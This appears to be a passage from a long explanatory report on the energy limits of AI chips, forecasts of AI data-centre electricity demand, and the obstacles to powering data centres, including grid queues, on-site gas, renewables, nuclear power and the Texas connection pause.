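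Ho and colleagues estimated the best possible CMOS chip by adding the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

> energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They gave each quantity a range, drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the result each time.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Basis |
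|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | bare multiplier, up to one with control circuits |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | at least one per switch |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | ten times better than today, up to today's |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | smallest plausible transistors, up to industry forecasts |
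| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 today |

Leakage, the current that escapes through switched-off transistors, was too small to include. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about sixteen times the energy, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way.

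At 35% a year, a 207-fold gain takes ln 207 ÷ ln 1.35, or about 18 years. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so progress at that rate would reach the limit around 2040.

| Remaining gain over the H100 | Years at 30% | Years at 35% | Years at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-fold (low) | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| 207-fold (central) | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,040-fold (high) | 26 | 23 | 21 |

These figures assume a fixed number format. If AI models could do all their work with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, chips would gain up to another factor of sixteen in energy efficiency, equivalent to about nine more years of improvement. Developers can do this only once, because few bits would be left to remove.

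Other papers suggest much less room for improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the minimum for CMOS as around 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation. Chips could then become only seven times as energy-efficient as the H100, and they would reach that limit before 2030. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) defines 1–100 femtojoules as the range for technologies beyond digital CMOS. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 16-bit work, about 3.4 femtojoules, falls within that range.

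The gap probably comes from how idealised the chip is. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, whereas most of the energy in a real system can go into moving data. By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, but fetching one 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80. Chips avoid using this much energy for every operation by reusing each fetched number many times. The 2040 date therefore looks optimistic for whole systems, unless engineers reduce the energy needed to move data as quickly as the energy needed for arithmetic.

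### Ways past the limit

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that discard information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to work backwards from every result to its inputs, so it could in principle use less energy than the limit. Landauer doubted that such a machine would be useful, because it would fill its memory with records of intermediate steps.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to avoid this. The machine records each step as it runs the calculation, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards. The reverse run removes the records one by one without irreversibly erasing them, leaving only the input and the answer.

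Reversible hardware also has to recover the energy in its circuits instead of turning it into heat. It can do this by charging and discharging the circuits gradually, which is called adiabatic switching. The energy lost per operation is roughly proportional to the circuit's speed, so running at half speed wastes about half as much energy per operation.

However, slower circuits are expensive. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose an adiabatic version cost the same and could halve its energy per operation by running at half speed. Its owner would need a second $30,000 chip to do the same work, but would save only $1,500 on electricity. Adiabatic chips would make economic sense only if they were far cheaper, or if electricity were so scarce that its price hardly mattered.

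Working reversible circuits are still far smaller than a processor with 80 billion transistors. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 superconducting circuit that adds 8-bit numbers and dissipates 24 kT per junction (its basic switching element). Such circuits operate at around 4 kelvin, so this is less heat than Landauer's limit at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin, and real ones need several times more.

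Other approaches reduce the distance data travels. Neuromorphic chips, loosely modelled on the brain, put memory and processing together, and analogue chips calculate with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. Neither has displaced digital processors for training large models. Two less radical changes are closer to wide use, according to the IEA. Stacking memory on top of processors shortens the wires between them, though it also concentrates heat. Optical links between racks are in early production, and links between chips should follow in 2027 or 2028. Nobody yet knows how much energy optical links will save across whole data centres.

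### Why total energy use still rises

When a task becomes cheaper, people do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the paradox for coal in 1865.

The IEA reports that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold over the same period, those data centres did about fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind. Major model providers reported only a threefold rise in active users. The calculation is crude, partly because the electricity also covers training, but it suggests that the average user's requests needed much more computation than before.

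The IEA finds that generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. For one medium-sized model, its estimates of the energy used by the AI chips alone range from 0.05 watt-hours for a short text answer to 50 watt-hours for an agentic task with reasoning. The agentic figure comes from scaling up token counts, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

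Agents use so much energy partly because they reprocess their earlier work at every step. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a user of the coding agent Claude Code reports using 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks of 2026, overwhelmingly from the agent rereading its working memory. Ten billion queries a day at 1 watt-hour each would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, while the same number of tasks at 50 watt-hours each would use about 180 terawatt-hours.

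Whether the rebound exceeds the saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If price falls in proportion to energy per task, then

> total energy ∝ (energy per task)^(1−ε)

A tenfold fall in energy per task cuts total energy by about two thirds if ε is 0.5, but roughly triples it if ε is 1.5. Measuring ε for AI is difficult because models improve while prices fall, so people may be buying more because the models are better, not because they are cheaper.

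The formula suits software better than chips. Software that halves the operations in a task also halves the chips and electricity it needs, so the price can fall by half. At Ho and colleagues' prices, a chip that uses half the electricity but costs the same to buy lowers the total cost by only about 5%. Use would have to double in response to that 5% to cancel out the electricity saved, which is implausible. But new chips usually also do more computation per dollar, which can increase demand a great deal. If power is the limiting factor, a company with more efficient chips may run more computation at the same site and use as much energy as before.

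In the 2010s, digital services grew much faster than their electricity use as companies moved their computing from inefficient private facilities into large cloud data centres. But Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies can't repeat that saving because they already use such data centres.

Some of the growth in AI's energy use would have happened without any gain in efficiency. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, attributes the growth largely to bigger and more capable models, which attract more customers. A rebound includes only the added use caused by lower costs. With chips' energy efficiency improving by 35% a year, the growth of computing capacity would have to slow from 2.6-fold to about 1.35-fold a year before electricity use levelled off.

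## How much electricity AI uses and is expected to need

Forecasts of AI's electricity demand cover one training run, one data centre, or all the world's data centres. Forecasters usually give the demand of a single run or data centre in gigawatts, because the difficulty is supplying that much power to one place at once. They usually give the worldwide total in terawatt-hours a year.

### One training run

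Epoch AI and EPRI project that the largest training runs will draw 4–16 gigawatts in 2030, compared with just over 100 megawatts in 2025. They start from the growth of training compute and divide it by the growth of two things that reduce the power a run needs:

> growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in duration)

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Each year, leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient, and training runs have become 26–50% longer. Middle values imply that the power used for training grew about 2.3-fold a year (4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.38)). Epoch AI directly measured 2.2-fold growth, so this method matches past growth well.

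The forecast differs from the past only in how fast training runs lengthen. Epoch AI and EPRI expect duration to grow by only 10–20% a year, because many runs already take more than 100 days and developers want to finish a model before newer methods overtake it. Doing the same computation in less time takes more power, so the power needed would grow about 2.8-fold a year (4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15)). Their final range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold.

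This small difference in growth rates accounts for most of the spread in the forecast. A run that drew 120 megawatts in mid-2025 (a round figure for illustration) would draw about 4 gigawatts at the start of 2030 if power grew 2.2-fold a year, and about 14 gigawatts if it grew 2.9-fold.

The high end of the forecast assumes that developers who can't train for longer will build bigger sites. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, especially once a single model costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast also leaves out most limits on supply. Epoch AI considers it uncertain whether power for the largest runs can grow this much by 2030, particularly at the high end.

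### One data centre

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that the largest sites get about 43% more computing capacity from each watt every year, close to the 40% improvement in the leading chips.

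| Date | Site with the record | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (expected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

In November 2026 Epoch AI named Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle, which once held the record, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites therefore need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

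Current plans suggest slower growth. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, compared with the 3.7 million planned for Hyperion. Another company could still announce a larger site, since the biggest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

Extending the trend in power to 2030 is even riskier. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. If that continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. A one-gigawatt site in mid-2026 would reach 11 gigawatts by the start of 2030 if its power doubled every year, or 18 if it doubled every ten months.

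A 16-gigawatt training run might not need a 16-gigawatt site, because developers can split a run across several data centres, as Google DeepMind has done.

### All data centres

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, by the IEA's estimate, or 55 gigawatts on average. That was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

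AI-focused data centres, which house large numbers of servers with AI chips, used roughly 150 terawatt-hours of this electricity, just under a third of the total. Their consumption grew by 50% in the year. The 150 terawatt-hour figure only approximates AI's use, because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

In its April 2026 report, the IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI-focused ones tripling their use to about 465. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, gives a slightly higher total of 1,000 terawatt-hours. That figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects policies that governments have adopted or proposed. AI-focused sites account for about three quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

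Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, it would exceed 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than the IEA expects all data centres to use. The forecast therefore depends on a sharp slowdown, which the IEA expects because chips, memory and electrical equipment are scarce and grid connections are slow. It also sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, once companies have relieved these shortages.

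The IEA's April report also describes three alternatives to this central forecast, which it calls the Base Case:

- **Lift-Off:** People adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and governments overcome the shortages. In the IEA's 2025 version, data centres tripled their electricity use by 2030, to about 1,250 terawatt-hours. The agency now expects this case to stay closer to the Base Case until 2030, because the shortages have become worse.
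- **Headwinds:** Adoption is slower, AI earns too little to justify the investment, and local opposition or a lack of electricity delays construction.
- **High Efficiency:** People use as much AI as in the Base Case, but smaller models and other savings reduce the electricity it takes.

One year of data is now available to test the 2025 forecast. The Base Case implied growth of about 15% a year from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. If growth is steady, that gives 476 for 2025, while the Lift-Off Case gives about 498. The IEA estimates that data centres actually used 485, which is 2% above the Base Case figure but lies between the two, so it can't show which case is right. The IEA made this estimate before the largest cloud companies had published their 2025 electricity use.

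### Tracking AI sites by satellite

The IEA also tracks construction using satellite images of 93 purpose-built AI data centres, from which it infers how much power each site could draw. The sites had a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts in September 2026, up from under 2 gigawatts two years earlier, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

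Satellite images are a good check on announcements, since companies can announce data centres they never build. But the images can't show how many servers a finished building contains or how heavily they are used, so the 17 gigawatts is capacity, not measured consumption. The growth rate doesn't apply to the whole sector, because a sample of large new sites will always show very fast growth when most of them started with little or no capacity.

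Lists of large sites also leave out some of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the total.

### Why forecasts disagree

A forecast based on announced projects can be far too high. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In Texas, where the record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, companies had requested connections for more than 230 gigawatts of large loads, mainly data centres, by January 2026. Developers often request power in several places for one project and build only where they can get it soonest. Others apply before they have customers or money. Nobody knows what share of the requests will lead to data centres, so forecasters who start from the same list can reach very different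 totals.

Confusing capacity with consumption produces a second large error. Tom's Hardware, citing the IEA's November outlook, reports that the world's data centres have about 120 gigawatts of capacity, but they drew an average of only 55 gigawatts in 2025. Some of that capacity is newer than the consumption figure, so the share of capacity in use is probably nearer half. Part of the gap arises because developers often secure a larger grid connection than they need at first, then add servers gradually. The IEA expects another 120 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. If all 240 gigawatts ran at full power all year, they would use 2,100 terawatt-hours, about twice the consumption the agency forecasts.

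This also explains part of an apparent disagreement between the IEA and Epoch AI. Epoch AI and EPRI find it plausible that AI data centres will have more than 100 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2030. At an average draw of 60–80% of capacity, 100 gigawatts of data centres would use 530–700 terawatt-hours a year, more than the IEA's 465. But the IEA's November outlook implies a similar amount of AI capacity, because three quarters of the 120 gigawatts to be added, or 90 gigawatts, would be for AI, on top of what already exists. The two therefore seem to agree roughly on how much capacity companies will build, and the gap in terawatt-hours depends on how fully companies use it.

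Forecasters also start from different evidence. The IEA bases its model on server shipments and industry projections for the next five years. In its Base Case, yearly shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. Epoch AI extends measured trends, which are much steeper. It finds that the computing capacity added each year is growing 2.5-fold annually. With energy efficiency improving by 40% a year, the power that new chips need is growing about 1.8-fold a year.

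The 17% and 1.8-fold figures are not strictly comparable, because the IEA counts chips and newer chips each draw more power. But that can explain only part of such a large gap. A shipment forecast reflects factories' limited capacity but may miss a surge in demand or production. Extending the recent trend includes the surge, but the result is reliable only if nothing interrupts that trend. The shipment forecast is probably the better guide for the next year or two, since companies can't install chips that nobody has made. Neither method has a good record yet for 2030, and the IEA's forecast would be much too low if manufacturers expanded faster than the industry now projects.

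### A small share of the world's electricity, in a few places

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres took about 1.7%. The agency forecasts 33,600 terawatt-hours for 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. If data centres use 950 to 1,000 terawatt-hours that year, they would take about 3%. They account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world demand up to 2030, and industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and other uses account for the rest.

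AI could also raise energy use outside data centres by making economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add 1–4% to the world's energy demand in 2035, counting fuels as well as electricity. That could well exceed the data centres' own consumption, since 1,000 terawatt-hours is about 0.8% of the world's final energy consumption. But the IEA also thinks that known uses of AI could save about 3% by 2035 if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them.

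The effect on some grids is much greater than the world average. In the United States, data centres will probably cause about half the growth in electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). Asianet Newsable reports that planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand their grids can now support, though companies will not build all of it.

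If the largest projected training run drew 16 gigawatts for 200 days, it would use about 77 terawatt-hours, less than 0.3% of the world's electricity in 2030. But throughout the run, one site or a small group of sites would need power equal to more than a third of Britain's current peak demand.

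## Getting power to data centres

A company planning a one-gigawatt site needs firm power, meaning electricity available at that site at any hour from the day the chips arrive. The world's total electricity supply is a poor guide to whether the company can get it. Engineers size power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026).

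The article argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't deliver it to them. This is right about energy over a whole year, but at peak hours some grids are also short of power plants. PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028.

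### From request to supply

In the United States, a new data centre joins a queue to connect to the grid. The grid operator adds the site to a computer model of the network at peak demand and looks for lines or transformers that would overload. It estimates the cost of the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. A second study covers the design and cost of the physical connection. If the developer accepts, both sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building. New power plants go through similar steps in a separate queue. For plants that signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months.

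Much of the delay comes from projects that nobody will build. Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge little for them. This encourages speculative and duplicate requests, which also inflate demand forecasts. Developers have withdrawn 72% of US requests made since 2000. If a project drops out after the operator assumed it would pay for an upgrade, the operator may have to redo its studies of later projects. One wind farm was already operating when a restudy raised its bill from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now study projects in groups and ask for larger deposits, but the backlog has kept growing.

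The connection needs a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. It may also need a new line, and the region may need a new power plant. Most of the waiting times in this table come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA report behind the demand forecast above. The figure for lines comes from a 2025 IEA report.

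| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre itself | 1–2 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
| Whole grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

The waits overlap, so their sum would overstate the total delay. A site beside a strong line with spare capacity may need little more than a transformer, while one that needs a new line may wait into the 2030s. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of US data-centre projects to miss their one-to-two-year schedules.

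Arshad also cites a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity only 2%. These rates make the strain look worse than it is, because data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% therefore amounts to about 1% of the whole grid, or half of what the grid adds in a year. That is still a lot for one industry, especially one that builds in a few places.

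### On-site gas

When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It scaled them back once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of backup batteries.

Developers have since announced far larger plans. Spencer and Singh count more than 100 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, mostly in the United States. Satellite images from February 2026 covered 50 gigawatts of these projects. About three quarters of that capacity showed no construction work, and only about 5% was complete. Spencer and Singh expect 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

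A site that makes all its own electricity needs spare turbines. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but a single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time. Suppose a site always draws 1 gigawatt from 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently of the others. It needs ten working turbines. If it owns n, the chance of having fewer than ten is

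> P(shortage) = Σ (k = 0 to 9) [n! ÷ (k! (n−k)!)] × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n−k)

where k is the number that work.

| Turbines owned | Capacity | Time short of power each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 gigawatts | 3,500 hours |
| 12 | 1.2 gigawatts | 171 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 gigawatts | 3.7 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 gigawatts | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 gigawatts | 3 minutes |

Spencer and Singh estimate that supplying one gigawatt takes 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts or more of turbine capacity, an overbuild of 30–70%, depending on the turbines and the reliability target. This calculation no longer holds if one cause, such as a fault in the only gas pipeline, stops every turbine at once. Protecting against that requires stored fuel or diesel generators.

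The spare equipment makes this electricity expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, it costs an estimated $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial customers in states such as Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power. In Europe it costs an estimated $190–300, compared with an average industrial price of $150.

On-site gas also ties a data centre's costs to the price of fuel. A turbine that is 40% efficient burns about 8.5 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, so each extra dollar per MBtu adds $8.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. European gas cost about $12 per MBtu in 2025, while Spencer and Singh assume $4 for cheap American gas. The $8 difference adds $68 per megawatt-hour.

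The Middle East conflict of 2026 has since damaged gas facilities at Ras Laffan in Qatar and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz. Spencer and Singh think the resulting energy crisis could change which fuels and locations data-centre companies choose, though its wider effects were still unknown when they wrote. Sites that burn domestic American gas are probably less exposed than sites in countries that import gas. The damage at Ras Laffan also cut supplies of helium, which chip factories need.

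On-site gas power is not necessarily quick either. Turbine orders rose 70% worldwide in 2025, and the leading manufacturers can make only 50–60 gigawatts a year. The head of the US power company NextEra expects a turbine ordered now to reach the market in "2030 or later", according to Energy Central.

### Solar power, batteries and nuclear reactors

Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for gas turbines. *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand*, a paper by the advocacy group Energy Innovation, reports that the Texas electricity market has added 28 gigawatts of solar, 15 of large batteries and 15 of wind since 2020, but only 4 of gas.

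Running a data centre on solar alone is much harder than adding solar to a grid. If panels produce 20% of their rated power on average, a site drawing a constant 1 gigawatt needs 5 gigawatts of panels, plus about 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 14 hours of darkness. Even with these, the site would be 12 gigawatt-hours short on a day with half the usual sunshine, so it needs more panels and batteries, or a backup generator.

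Spencer and Singh find that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour at about the same cost as contracts that match it only in total over a year. Getting close to 100% costs more because the last part of the supply is the most expensive.

Nuclear reactors run day and night, but new ones will arrive too late for the present shortage. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 megawatts from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that is scheduled to restart in 2027. Few closed reactors are in usable condition, so restarts can add only a little power. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant, but that plant is already running, so the deal adds no power to the grid.

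Companies have also made agreements for small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The IEA counts agreements for 45 gigawatts, up from 25 at the end of 2024. These agreements are conditional, and the first reactors should start around 2030.

### Flexible connections

A data centre may be able to connect years earlier if it can stop drawing grid power for a few hours when demand peaks. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Fortune (2026) that utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably. Utilities may instead offer a provisional connection, which lets them interrupt the supply when the grid is strained.

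Suppose the contract allows cuts for 0.25% of the year, or 22 hours. A company that stopped its chips during the cuts would lose 0.25% of its computing, far less than it would lose by waiting several years. Training can pause, but many users expect an inference service to run all the time, so the company may want batteries. At an assumed $100 per kilowatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt site could cover one-hour cuts for $100 million. If all 22 hours came in one heatwave, the site would need either $2.2 billion of batteries or a generator, which would be cheaper.

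RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* finds that faster connections, easier permits and better use of existing lines could free a significant amount of power by 2030, though its estimates are uncertain. Flexible connections can help only up to a point, because as new data centres use up the grid's spare off-peak capacity, the operator has to cut their supply more often, and eventually the region needs more power plants and lines.

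### Data centres in orbit

Google is exploring a solar-powered data centre in space, according to Works in Progress. In a suitable orbit it would get almost constant sunlight, and it would need no grid connection. But supplying 1 gigawatt would take 2.9 square kilometres of panels at 25% efficiency, since sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre.

The chips turn that electricity into heat, and in a vacuum the only way to lose heat is to radiate it. A surface at T kelvin radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 27°C this is 459 watts, or 918 for a flat plate that radiates from both sides, so the radiators would cover at least 1.1 square kilometres. An operator would have to launch all of this along with the chips, then run it without technicians on site. Orbital sites are therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage this decade.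 Whether they could do so later depends on the cost of launches and repairs.

### Sudden swings in demand

A site can be hard to supply even if it has enough electricity on average. The chips that train a model calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their demand rises and falls together. Spencer and Singh cite swings of around half a site's rated capacity in less than a second. Demand from one block of an AI data centre rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second.

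A running gas turbine can typically change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30-megawatt turbine would take 96 seconds to follow that jump. Unless something else absorbs the jump, it can damage equipment or disturb the voltage for nearby customers.

Capacitors can cover the first milliseconds, and batteries the next seconds and minutes. In this example, a battery would supply 24 megawatts at first and less as the turbine caught up, for a total of only about 0.32 megawatt-hours. Operators can also smooth demand by giving the chips useless calculations to do, but this wastes electricity. Spencer and Singh think data centres could have 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. These batteries can also help a site through brief interruptions in grid supply.

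### Effects on the energy transition

Replacing fossil fuels with low-carbon electricity in transport, heating and industry requires the same grids, transformers and engineers that data centres need. The IEA warned in 2025 that growth in data centres could slow electrification, hold back manufacturing or make power less affordable.

AI is only part of the reason for the turbine shortage. American buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, around 10% of it directly for data centres. Another 24 gigawatts went to states where data centres are numerous or growing quickly, so AI may have influenced those orders too. Buyers outside the United States, who made up nearly 60% of the world market, mostly had other reasons for ordering.

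AI companies also pay for new supply. The technology sector signed about 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewable energy in 2025. These agreements are long-term contracts to buy a generator's output. The generator may be far from the data centre and may produce power at different hours, so the data centre can run on gas or coal while its owner pays for wind power.

Coal supplied about 30% of the electricity that data centres physically used, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* (2025). The IEA expects renewables to supply more than a third by 2030, gas around 30% and coal about 20%. Gas generation would more than double, because total demand doubles and gas's share rises. The IEA also expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

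### The United States, China and Europe

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. In 2025 China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The gap in firm power is smaller, because wind and solar farms on average produce well below their rated capacity. Coal remains important to China's data centres.

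Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, found on a tour of China's AI sites that people regarded energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). But plentiful electricity was not enough to give China the lead in AI computing. The United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

American data-centre developers are relying heavily on gas, and on-site plants for data centres make up more than a third of all planned US gas capacity. For the grid as a whole, the Niskanen Center projects that by 2030 gas and nuclear plants will contribute only 37 gigawatts of new capacity at peak demand, compared with 26 from wind and solar and 55 from storage and hybrid plants. Much of the new supply at peak hours would therefore depend on batteries, which have to be charged from other sources.

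The European Union's data-centre capacity has grown more slowly than the world average over the past decade, and the European Commission wants to triple it within five to seven years. High gas prices make on-site generation a poor alternative to a grid connection in Europe. Data centres there have turned to renewable contracts, which grew from about 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2021 to nearly 15 in 2025. Carnegie finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana.

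### Whether companies can buy their way out

Some researchers think these obstacles matter less than most people believe. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), an essay by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, is subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". The economic argument is that companies spending huge sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity, which fullmetalresearcher also notes in *The real bottleneck*.

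Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Spencer and Singh estimate that a leading AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. At $45,000 per kilowatt, spread over five years and ignoring interest, a chip that needs 1.4 kilowatts of site capacity costs $1.44 an hour before electricity. If the site draws 75% of its capacity on average, the chip uses 1.05 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour.

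| Electricity price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per chip-hour | Total per chip-hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (cheap US grid power) | $0.06 | $1.50 | 4% |
| $150 (average EU industrial price) | $0.16 | $1.60 | 10% |
| $200 (on-site gas, US) | $0.21 | $1.65 | 13% |
| $300 (on-site gas, Europe, high estimate) | $0.32 | $1.75 | 18% |

Paying $200 per megawatt-hour for electricity instead of $60 raises the cost of a chip-hour by only 10%. If the equipment lasted ten years, electricity at $200 would still make up only 23% of that cost.

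Delay costs far more than expensive electricity. On the same assumptions, a finished 1-gigawatt site loses $9 billion of its value each year, even if it stands idle. The expensive electricity would add about $0.9 billion a year, which is what the site loses in five or six weeks. A company with chips ready to install should therefore accept almost any plausible electricity price to start sooner.

Higher prices don't immediately increase turbine production. While factories are at full capacity, a company that pays more gets its turbine earlier and another buyer waits longer. Spencer and Singh expect the industry to be adding about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. Powering all of them with on-site gas, with 50% spare capacity, would take 30 gigawatts of turbines a year, about half of what the leading manufacturers can make now. AI companies might be able to afford that, but it would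 leave fewer turbines for other buyers.

US grid operators mostly handle connection requests in order of arrival, so a company can't simply pay for an earlier place, though Works in Progress proposes auctions that would allow this. Anthropic blames "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes" for years-long delays to new power plants and lines. Contrary to Epoch AI's essay, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing. The argument from cost is convincing for the 2030s, when manufacturers will have had time to respond, but much weaker for a site that has to open in two years, particularly if the neighbours object.

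### The Texas pause and local votes

In Texas, large electricity users had requested 474 gigawatts by August 2026, up from about 63 at the end of 2024. Data centres accounted for roughly 90% of the 474. The state's record peak demand, set in July 2026, is 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

ERCOT had planned to study a first group of requests together, in a process called Batch Zero, and decide how much power each project could have. To take part, most developers had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is about 0.1% of the cost of a leading AI data centre, so it probably deterred few well-funded companies.

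On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and to approve no more connections until the audits were finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers have to disclose their finances, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbours. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, postponed Batch Zero.

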